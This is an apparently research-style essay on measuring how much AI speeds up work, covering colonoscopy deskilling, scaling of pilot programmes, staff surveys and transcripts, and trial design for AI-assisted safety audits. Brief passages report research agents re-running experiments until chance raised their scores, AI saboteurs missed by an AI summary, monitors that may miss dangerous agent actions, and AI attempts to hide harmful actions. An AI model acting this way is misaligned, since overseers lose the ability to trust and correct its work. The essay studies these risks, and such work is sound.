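All these comparisons assume that work without AI shows what would have happened if nobody had introduced AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

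| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4 |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3 |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in colonoscopies done without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier colonoscopies. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences, but the example shows that AI can appear to help or harm detection depending on the baseline.

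Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it, and suggest that this could have lowered the no-AI rates in earlier randomised trials. Those trials would then have overstated the benefit of AI. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's no-AI group had also been using AI.

The fall may also have other causes, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors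 and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that a few months was enough for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the software was off.

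Pedersen and colleagues tested whether a loss of skill persists. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Among experienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The inexperienced doctors' share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Neither group showed a clear lasting loss or gain in skill.

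Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was no longer available, so any loss of attention could be temporary. But the Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI, some of its inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and it did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm that AI weakens doctors' skills.

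AI may also raise the baseline by improving people's unaided work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better when they performed colonoscopies themselves than trainees who learned without it, although the study included only six doctors. If AI teaches people what to look for, a trial that compares their work with and without it will understate its value.

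The Veterans Affairs study is less exposed to this problem in either direction because it compared facilities that received AI with facilities that did not, so doctors in the control group were not switching the software on and off from day to day. It still found a benefit, which suggests that a weakened control group cannot explain all of the gains in earlier trials.

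## What happens when successful pilots of public programmes are scaled up

Economists have seen many public programmes benefit a small group in a trial, then lose some or all of that benefit when a charity or government extends them to everyone. The economist John List calls this a "voltage drop" in his book *The Voltage Effect*, which Athenarium's *Voltage effects and vital signs* summarises. Colonoscopy software also found many more adenomas in some early trials than in some everyday ones. An AI company takes a similar risk when it gives a new tool to every audit team after one team does well with it.

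### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter about a savings plan. It makes people more likely to act without forbidding anything or changing their financial incentives much. After academics published many successful trials of nudges, governments set up teams called nudge units to use them.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with those run by two large American government nudge units. The units shared the results of every trial they had run since 2015, so unsuccessful trials were not left out. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the units' trials.

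| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People in all trials | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect a trial had an 80% chance of detecting (points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Average effect (points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |

Most of the gap comes from selective publication. The strongest result was just above the usual threshold for statistical significance in nine of the journal papers and just below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was only a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result, either because journals rejected it or because researchers never wrote it up. Correcting for this lowers the average effect in the journal trials from 8.7 points to 3.9, which accounts for 66% of the gap.

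In a fuller model, selective publication accounts for 77% of the gap and the type of nudge for about 20%. Academics more often spoke to people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, and both seem to work better than the letters and emails that governments mostly send. The 77% estimate has a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the split is rough.

Selective publication inflates published effects more when trials are small, because a small trial reaches significance only if the effect is large or looks large by chance. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would have happened if the units' nudges had been tested in trials as small as the academics' and published as selectively. The average published effect would have been about 3.4 points instead of 1.4. With small trials but no selective publication, it would have stayed at 1.4.

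Experts who knew the published work overestimated the units' average effect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess it, the median academic said 4.0 points and the median nudge practitioner said 1.95. The practitioners had run more field trials and had presumably seen more failures.

The units did not repeat the academics' nudges, so this is not a direct test of scaling. But it suggests that much of an apparent voltage drop can come from overestimating the original effect. The 1.4-point effect may still be good value, since changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing.

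### The same teachers under a charity and a government

Earlier trials in Kenya and India found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, which the schools could decline to renew if the teachers did badly. The Kenyan government wanted to adopt the idea nationally. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the government's pilot, comparing two organisations that ran the same programme at the same time.

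The study covered 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces, randomly split into three groups of 64. One group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one got a teacher on an identical contract through the Ministry of Education, and one got none. After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without a contract teacher, roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. The gain in the ministry's schools was 0.02, which is close to zero.

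This contrast depends on a statistical adjustment. The ministry's schools had higher test scores before the programme began. Without a correction for this, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry. Bold and colleagues found no worrying faults in the randomisation or the tests, and concluded that the imbalance was due to chance. If so, the correction is reasonable, because schools that start ahead tend to finish ahead. Even so, the corrected difference of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the trial is good evidence of a gap but not proof.

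Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The ministry's schools had a contract teacher for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 in the charity's schools. The ministry's schools also received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay. Longer pay delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores.

Politics may also have mattered. In October 2010, while the trial was still running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and the government agreed in September 2011. Teachers who expect a permanent job however well they perform have less reason to impress their school. Surveys of the teachers suggest that the dispute weakened performance only in the schools the ministry ran, although Bold and colleagues call this finding tentative. A trial in a few dozen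 schools would probably not have provoked the union.

The national programme also left out training that seemed to work. In half of the schools that received a teacher, Bold and colleagues had trained the school's management committee, which included parents, to supervise that teacher. Where schools had this training and also paid the teacher more, pupils gained about 0.4 standard deviations, and some of the ministry's schools did well too. The training was expensive and slow, and the government dropped it. The version of the pilot closest to the national programme had the worst results. Each version included only a few schools, and Bold and colleagues have no test scores from the national programme, so nobody knows how much dropping the training hurt pupils' results.

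But the charity's version worked about as well across eight provinces as contract teachers had in the earlier trials. Changing who ran the programme seems to have reduced its effect more than taking it to new places did.

### How well one result predicts the next

There is also broader evidence, beyond the Kenyan case, that results vary between settings. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) examines how well evaluations of the same type of development programme predict one another, using 635 papers on 20 types of programme, including school meals, microfinance and contract teachers. *Generalisability* (Collins) reports that one study correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of the effect's size were typically wrong by about 249%.

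Larger trials alone would not fix this. In a 2019 presentation of the research, Vivalt estimated that sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation between results. Staying in the same country may not help much either. *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* quotes an analysis of the data which found that a result from Kenya does not predict other results from Kenya very well.

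Vivalt also found smaller effects when governments ran programmes than when academics or charities did, even after accounting for study size. Governments may take on harder cases, so this comparison cannot show that government management causes the difference. The Kenyan trial is better evidence on that point because who ran the programme in each school was chosen at random.

Some effects are consistent across studies. The 2019 presentation identifies three for which one study predicts the direction of another at least 90% of the time: bed nets against malaria, text-message reminders to improve attendance, and conditional cash transfers to raise school enrolment. Cash transfers are particularly well studied, with 36 results on enrolment. Families receive the money only if they meet a condition, such as sending their children to school. The effect may be consistent partly because the programme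 pays directly for the outcome it is supposed to change, so it depends less on the skill and motivation of the people delivering it. For microfinance and financial literacy training, by contrast, predictions of direction were only slightly better than a coin toss for most outcomes.

This evidence comes from separate studies in different places, not from following a single pilot as it grew. It also concerns the direction of the effect more than its size. Bold and colleagues cite deworming as a charity programme that governments have scaled up successfully, but do not report whether the health or schooling benefits stayed the same.

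### When the pilot's success was luck

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, attribute failures at scale to weak statistical evidence, unusual participants and unusual situations. *The Voltage Effect* adds spillovers and the cost of delivery as causes.

Weak evidence comes first because a pilot may succeed by chance. In *Will It Scale?* (2024), Al-Ubaydli and List describe a programme that a government expanded after a promising result, only for later studies to find that it did not work. How often this happens depends on how many of the ideas people try are any good. *To Replicate or Not To Replicate* builds on a standard calculation of the probability that a positive finding is true. In its simplest form:

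P(works | positive) = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

Here π is the share of tried ideas that work, power is the chance that a trial detects an idea that works, and α is the chance that a useless idea passes the test.

Suppose a company tries 1,000 AI tools and 100 of them work. Trials with 80% power detect 80 of the 100. At a 5% significance level, 45 of the 900 useless tools also pass, so 80 of the 125 tools with a positive result work, or 64%. If the trials are smaller and have only 30% power, they detect 30 useful tools and still pass 45 useless ones, so only 40% of the tools with a positive result work.

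| Share of tried tools that work | Positive results that are true, at 80% power | Positive results that are true, at 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 40% |
| 30% | 87% | 72% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% |

If a tool also passes a second, independent trial, the 64% rises to about 97% and the 40% to 80%.

The calculation assumes that each trial has one outcome, chosen in advance. If a company measures five unrelated outcomes and counts success on any of them, a useless tool has a 23% chance of passing. If 10% of tools work, at most a third of positive results are then correct, however large the trials are.

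Luck also inflates the results of tools that do work. In a trial with 30% power, a real effect has to look larger than it is to reach significance, and significant results average about 1.8 times the true effect. With 80% power, they average only about 1.1 times the true effect. A company that adopted a useful tool after a small pilot would therefore usually see less benefit than the pilot suggested, even if nothing went wrong in the rollout.

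This arithmetic depends on π, which nobody knows, so the 10% here is only an illustration. *Beware of questionable front page articles warning you to beware of questionable front page articles* (2015) objects to the common assumption that 90% of the hypotheses scientists test are false. It also points out that scientists could easily raise their success rate by testing trivial ideas, so a low π is not necessarily a sign of bad science. Both points are fair, but researchers can learn something about false positives from the results themselves. *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution* models the distribution of test statistics and estimates that 65% of results that narrowly reach significance are probably false positives.

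### Unusual participants, unusual situations and side effects

People who join a pilot may differ from those who get the programme later. Bold and colleagues sampled only schools with many pupils per teacher, where an extra teacher might help more than elsewhere. Motivation can also differ. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 randomised trials and several large trials on COVID-19 vaccination to examine how motivation helps explain why nudges work better in some trials than in others.

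The situation in a pilot can be just as unusual. An academic running a pilot can talk to a few hundred people in person, but a city running the full programme usually has to send a letter. Conversable Economist's *The Generalizability Problem, the Natural Field Experiments Answer* discusses a 2026 *Nature* article in which List recommends reducing this problem in the original study by observing people as they go about their lives.

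Spillovers are effects on people or resources outside the pilot's comparison, and they may be too small to notice until the programme grows. Al-Ubaydli and List give an example from Seattle, where some Uber customers received a $5 coupon. These customers took more rides than those without one, and the additional earnings covered the discount. When Uber offered coupons to a larger group, there were not enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. The first experiment correctly measured a coupon's effect on one customer but was too small to show how thousands of coupons would affect the availability of drivers.

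Delivery can also become more expensive or less careful. World Vision works in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, so the government could not simply have asked it to run the whole programme. When a pilot's success depends on close supervision, an organisation that expands it has to pay for much more supervision or supervise less closely.

Each of these causes has a plausible counterpart in AI-assisted safety work, but the evidence for them is uneven.

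| Cause | Counterpart in AI-assisted safety work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | A team tries many tools or methods and adopts one that scored well by luck | Documented in part: research agents re-ran experiments until chance gave them a higher score. Nobody knows how many tools companies have adopted this way. |
| Unusual participants | Experts and enthusiasts try a tool first, and colleagues who use it less well get it later | Conjecture for safety teams. In METR's second trial of programmers, selection probably worked the other way, because some who expected most from AI stayed out. |
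| Unusual situations | The pilot uses tasks that suit the tool, or a different model from the one that matters | Documented: one of the automated researchers' ideas gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and tools that helped with planted flaws did not help predict what caused natural behaviours. |
| Spillovers | AI produces so much work that reviewers check all of it less carefully, including work done without AI | Conjecture: Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under pressure to miss more errors, but nobody has measured this in a safety team. |
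| Worse delivery | Specialists read the transcripts during the pilot, but busy staff later read only the AI's summary | Documented in part: in Anthropic's sabotage test, a researcher who read transcripts caught saboteurs that the AI's summary had missed. That companies will read less as they expand is conjecture. |

The documented cases come from experiments on methods and tools. No published study seems to have followed an AI tool from a pilot in one safety team to routine use across a company, so nobody can yet estimate how much of the pilot's benefit would remain at that scale.

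Of these conjectures, spillovers deserve the most attention because an ordinary pilot is unlikely to detect them. Suppose that ten teams each write 8 reports a week and share a group of reviewers who can carefully check 100. If one team gets an AI tool and doubles its output, the reviewers receive 88 reports and can still check them all. If every team does the same, they receive 160 and must skip 60 or spend less time on each. A randomised trial within one team would have found a large gain and no loss of quality, and both findings would have been correct while only that team had the tool. The shortage of reviewers would play the same role as the shortage of drivers in Seattle.

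### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A government that hires 18,000 teachers may have to accept weaker candidates as it goes along, but every copy of an AI model is identical. Any loss of quality has to come from how the model is used, including the instructions people give it, the data it has access to and the time people spend checking its work. These can still vary as much as the management of Kenyan schools did.

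Using exact copies of a model also spreads its errors. If a blind spot in the model caused one audit team to miss a flaw during the pilot, every team could miss that flaw after the rollout.

AI models may also improve between the pilot and the rollout, which would make the pilot's estimate too low. A tool that failed in a pilot a year ago might succeed now. However, an update can make a model worse at a particular job, for example if it starts refusing requests it used to accept. If a company replaces the model after its pilot, the pilot's estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

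Unrepresentative participants may be less of a problem in pilots for safety work than in pilots of public programmes. A nudge unit has to generalise from hundreds of people to millions, but an AI company's pilot could include a large share of the safety researchers who will ever use the tool. It is harder to choose representative tasks, because the models and faults that researchers most need to examine may not exist yet.

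Finally, an auditing tool could become less useful because it works. If developers train their models to remove the flaws it finds, the flaws it misses will make up a growing share of those that remain. Its success rate on new models would then fall, even if the same staff used the same software with the same care. This too is conjecture, but contract teachers did not face this problem, because teaching one class well did not make the next class harder to teach.

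## Surveys, usage records and company estimates

Companies mostly learn how AI is changing their work by asking staff or by studying records such as code, transcripts and computing bills. This evidence covers far more work than any trial, but it has no control group, so someone has to guess how the work would have gone without AI.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics, PhD students and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work. One question was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

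AI can save a lot of time without improving the research much, because it changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, although the project hardly needs one.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew that programmers in METR's first trial had greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them, so they may have corrected for the same mistake. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Its researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could inspect public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

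The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited mostly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and the professional contacts of METR's staff. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its staff and their contacts responded at far higher rates. People who use AI heavily reported larger gains, so if they were more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general. The answers were mostly consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

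### Three measures of uplift

The difference between speed and value is an old problem in economics. When prices fall, people buy different things, so the saving depends on whether we price their old purchases or their new ones. METR applies this idea to time by distinguishing "old tasks", which someone would do on a typical day without AI, from "new tasks", which they choose to do once they have it.

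Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the formulas. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours that a kind of task takes without and with AI. Let x⁰ and x¹ be how many of those tasks a person does before and after getting AI, and let u be the value of everything they do. Adding up over all kinds of task:

uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

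Under certain assumptions, these always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

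The old tasks take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 8/6, or +33%. The new tasks take 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or +41%.

The first measure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time to tasks that AI has made faster. The last is too high because it includes savings on hours that nobody would have spent without AI. The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the further apart the measures are. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same value formula gives increases of 67%, 124% and 200% for the three measures.

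METR's researchers call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", a task people do only because AI has made it quick. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began making personal apps when Claude could produce a working one on the first attempt. Each app would once have taken months, more time than he thought it was worth. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, for such tasks, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

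The ordering holds only if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. As METR notes, people act on how much they believe AI helps, and this alone could reverse the ordering.

### An auditor with cheap tests

These assumptions are especially doubtful in safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor works 40 hours a week. A careful investigation takes 10 hours and finds one serious flaw on average. A routine test takes 2 hours without AI and 6 minutes with it. The first five tests find two serious flaws in total, but the next 195 find only one more because they mostly repeat the first five.

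| | Without AI | With AI, many more tests | With AI, more investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 3 | 2 | 3.95 |
| Routine tests | 5 | 200 | 5 |
| Serious flaws found | 5 | 5 | about 6 |
| Uplift on new tasks | | 10.5 | 1.24 |
| Uplift in value | | 1.0 | 1.19 |

An auditor who uses AI to run 200 tests does work that would have taken 420 hours without it, so a record of time saved would show a 10.5-fold gain. However, the number of serious flaws the auditor finds does not increase. If the auditor had spent the saved hours on investigation, they would have found one more flaw, but the time savings would have looked trivial.

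The uplift on old tasks is 40/30.5, or 1.31, which is higher than the uplift in value in both cases. The usual ordering does not hold here because running forty times as many tests does not find forty times as many flaws. The auditor who ran 200 tests also misjudged what they were worth. An auditor may never learn which flaws an extra investigation would have found, whereas someone who builds a useless app soon notices that they never open it.

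### Time savings in coding transcripts

Amy Deng of METR tried to estimate uplift from work transcripts, without asking people or taking AI away from them. Seven of METR's technical staff provided 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. An AI judge read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful part of the work without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which she measured by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

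The ratios ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two main agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. METR's first trial had developers do one task at a time, so it could have missed gains from running several agents at once.

Deng calls each ratio a soft upper bound on that person's real uplift. It measures uplift only on new tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and said they would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. The judge's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's estimates for the same work. When several staff members guessed their own time savings for a few days, every guess was below the calculated figure.

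Time spent on other work usually lowers the overall gain further. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, which is 2.5 times as much. The ratio is only a soft upper bound, because the overall gain could exceed it if AI helped even more with work that the transcripts do not cover.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For 41 core contributors, AI judges estimated that 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that figure is based on only 101 working days. The three judges largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but the highest estimate was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved.

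Both methods count work that people accepted. If a laboratory applied them to audits, they would count the hours saved on a report even if it had a serious mistake that nobody noticed.

### What Anthropic publishes about itself

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

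Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and discussion, faster coding can increase output only up to a limit. A reader of his post calculated that output could at most double if planning and discussion originally took half of an engineer's time. An eightfold rise would then mean that planning and discussion have also become faster, or that engineers now write a lot of code that needs less of them. In the second case, much of the new code would count as a Cadillac task. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done.

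In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question was about projects they would have worked on regardless, so it comes closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical and calls for credible measurements of uplift inside the company.

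Redwood's essay also shows that a staff estimate is of little use for judging overall progress until someone converts it. Anthropic thought it would need about ten times the uplift it observed to double its rate of progress. The essay's guess is that making researchers' labour five times as fast would be enough.

Small surveys can also have simpler flaws. Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that survey and criticised its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

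In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and where computing power goes. It reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

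This rating measures who did the work, so a company could raise the share even by giving Claude tasks it does badly. Claude may also misjudge its own role, and the Claude model that does the rating may make the same mistake.

| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | Separates safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code | Lines of code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | No |
| 8 times as much code | Lines merged per engineer per day | No |
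| 4 times the output | The median guess of 130 research staff | No |
| 26% of research led by AI | Claude's ratings of sampled tasks | No |
| 12% of research computing | Computing power used for AI-driven research | No |
| 6% of research computing | Computing power used for safety work | Yes |

The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) and cover a single week. The 6% is a share of computing power, so a rise in it would not by itself show that the research had improved. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share may understate the company's effort.

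The choice of cases can matter as much as what a company counts. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and asked AI models to suggest a next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, but publishing only the first would have made the models seem like better researchers than they were.

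METR, an outside organisation, checked some of these claims in autumn 2026 by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

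Anthropic said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of that report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements are true, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's assessment was about capabilities, and nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for safety research.

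### Whether safety keeps pace and which errors escape

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, and several could help fill this gap. A company could survey safety teams and other teams, and compare how well AI does on safety tasks and on capability tasks. It could also run randomised trials of both kinds of work, which would be more reliable but take much more effort. Comparing AI's performance on the two kinds of tasks requires better tests, because most existing ones are about software engineering and few cover work such as interpretability.

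All of these compare how much AI helps each kind of research. They don't show whether safety research is advancing fast enough for the models that companies are building, which would require a measure of safety progress. Capabilities are easier to track. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own curve the month before. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on capability limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Companies can read this measure of capability from a graph, but somebody still has to decide what "good enough" understanding and monitoring means and how to test for it.

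A company could estimate how many AI-made errors escape review by following samples of AI-generated work, a method that Chan and colleagues describe but rate as difficult. People and AI often write different parts of the same document, so the company has to track who wrote what. Reviewers may also disagree about whether something in a research paper is a defect at all.

A falling rate of recorded errors can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 pieces of AI-written code contain 100 defects. Reviewers catch 60, and 20 of the remaining 40 are found later. The company records that 20 of 80 known defects escaped review, or 25%, although the true share is 40%. If it then cuts back on later testing and only 10 are found, the recorded share falls to 10 of 70, or 14%, even though review has not improved and 30 defects stay undetected instead of 20.

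Two of the other metrics could partly make up for this. In one, a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a safe copy of its working environment and counts how many attempts its safeguards catch. As with planted flaws, the company knows how many attempts there were, but they may not resemble real ones. In the other, the company logs real attempts by AI systems to subvert its work, but the log leaves out any that nobody detects.

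No AI developer seems to publish regular figures on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, or on what share of AI-made errors escapes review. Anthropic comes closest on errors. It looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the bugs were real and had escaped the checks in place at the time. But the result covers only bugs that had already caused an incident, and Anthropic did not report how many of them AI had written or how many false alarms the review produced.

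Anthropic's figures on oversight are harder to interpret. IT之家 reports that automated monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000. The low block rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitors miss many dangerous actions. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check measurements like these. To determine which explanation is right, the evaluators would need to find out what the monitors had missed.

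### What records can do that trials cannot

Records can cover events too rare for a trial. At the rate Anthropic reports, monitors block about one agent decision in 47,000, so a trial with 10,000 decisions would probably include no blocked decisions. Records can also follow a piece of work for months after a trial would have ended, which matters when a defect appears only in use. They don't require anyone to give up AI, and reluctance to do that weakened METR's second trial.

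Surveys, usage records and company estimates can show effects on a whole organisation, such as overloaded reviewers, that a trial within one team would miss. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code. It doesn't say whether reviewers became less careful. A company could find out by tracking defects along with the amount of code each reviewer handles.

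Surveys can collect information that isn't recorded anywhere else. METR asked its respondents whether AI systems had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, and a company could ask its safety staff the same question. Repeating a survey also makes people's beliefs easier to check. The median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR wants to ask the same people again, which would show whether their later reports match their forecasts, but not whether the reports or forecasts are accurate.

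An upper bound can be useful even without a control group. If Deng's method is sound, the person with a ratio of about 1.5 did not become ten times as productive at coding with Claude Code, even if they may have felt that they did. A safety team could similarly use its own transcripts to rule out exaggerated claims with little effort. The team would learn much less from a high ratio, because it could come from better audits or from 200 tests that mostly repeat one another.

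## Study designs that could give a credible answer

Suppose a company audits its AI models for hidden flaws before release and has built an AI assistant for its auditors. It wants to know whether auditors who use the assistant miss fewer serious flaws.

### The outcome and the comparison

The company plants flaws in copies of some models and measures the catch rate, the share of planted flaws that auditors correctly describe. It plants only serious flaws that its routine tests would miss. Every auditor gets the same time per model, so neither group can do better by working longer. Some models have no planted flaw, so the company can also count false alarms.

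*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing one primary outcome in advance and stating how large a change would matter in practice. The company chooses the catch rate and decides that a rise of ten percentage points would justify adopting the assistant. It will also report false alarms, but if they fall while the catch rate stays the same, it can't count that as success.

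A planted flaw is still a proxy. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before the study starts, how good a proxy is. If the company's head of safety says that even a 20-point rise on these flaws would not change any decision, the company should plant flaws that are a better proxy.

The company must also decide what "without AI" means, because its auditors probably already use a general chatbot to write code. If the comparison group keeps the chatbot, the trial measures what the new assistant adds, which is what the company needs to know before adopting it. Taking the chatbot away would instead measure the value of AI as a whole. With a third group, the company could measure both, but it would need about 50% more auditors. Paskov and colleagues recommend stating which earlier tool or way of working the AI replaces.

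Both groups should use the same software, with the assistant switched off for one of them. Otherwise one group could do better because of its screen layout rather than the assistant. The company should also measure how well each auditor uses AI and split skilled and unskilled users evenly between the groups.

### What to randomise, and how many auditors it takes

Suppose that auditors catch 60% of planted flaws without the assistant, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. The usual formula for the number of planted flaws in each group is:

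n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

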